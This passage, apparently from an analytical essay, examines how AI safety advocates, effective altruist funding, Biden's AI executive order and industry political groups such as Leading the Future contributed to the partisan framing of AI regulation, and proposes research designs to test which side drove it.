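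If Leicht is right, safety advocates made an attractive target. They were few, and their most famous supporter had gone to prison. They added to their weakness themselves, mainly by relying on one large donor and by not making the fellowships' funding obvious to everyone. Parents worried about chatbots are much riskier to attack.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future spent millions to defeat, told Weigel that the industry group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman". Bores was not a neutral observer. But within days the group's nonprofit arm was running ads that asked lawmakers for AI standards to protect children, jobs and intellectual property, so the group apparently did not oppose all regulation.

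The fellowship story made enemies for AI safety in the industry but did not give it a party label, since committee leaders from both parties two months later signed the House letter that criticized AI safety research. The label came mostly from Biden's order.

Advocates bear some responsibility for that order, since RAND staff helped draft its reporting rules. Some in the movement later called it careless to support a policy with only one party behind it. In their defense, Congress was not close to passing a binding rule in 2023, so waiting for Republican support could have meant no rule at all. Republicans also complained more about the order's equity provisions than about the reporting rules, and Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI without RAND's help.

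The AI industry also contributed to the partisan coding, for example through Greg Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC. Irwin and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, included executives from Sacks's venture capital firm and a consultant who apparently manages Vice President Vance's relations with donors. Democrats who see AI companies as part of Trump's coalition got that idea from ties like these rather than from effective altruists.

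Better evidence could separate the advocates' part from the industry's:

- **Records of how Leading the Future began.** If its founders were raising money before SB 1047, or mostly discussed copyright and state consumer laws, they would probably have organized anyway. If their early messages are full of SB 1047 and effective altruism, the advocates provoked them.
- **Lobbying against comparable bills.** Researchers could match state AI bills that would cost companies about the same, where only some have backers with effective altruist funding. Similar spending against both kinds would suggest that companies respond to the cost and not to the sponsors.
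- **An experiment on legislators or their staff.** Everyone would read the same testing bill, but a random half would learn that its supporters had received money from Coefficient Giving. If support fell in both parties, the funding itself would be the problem. If it fell only among Republicans, the money would have become a party cue.
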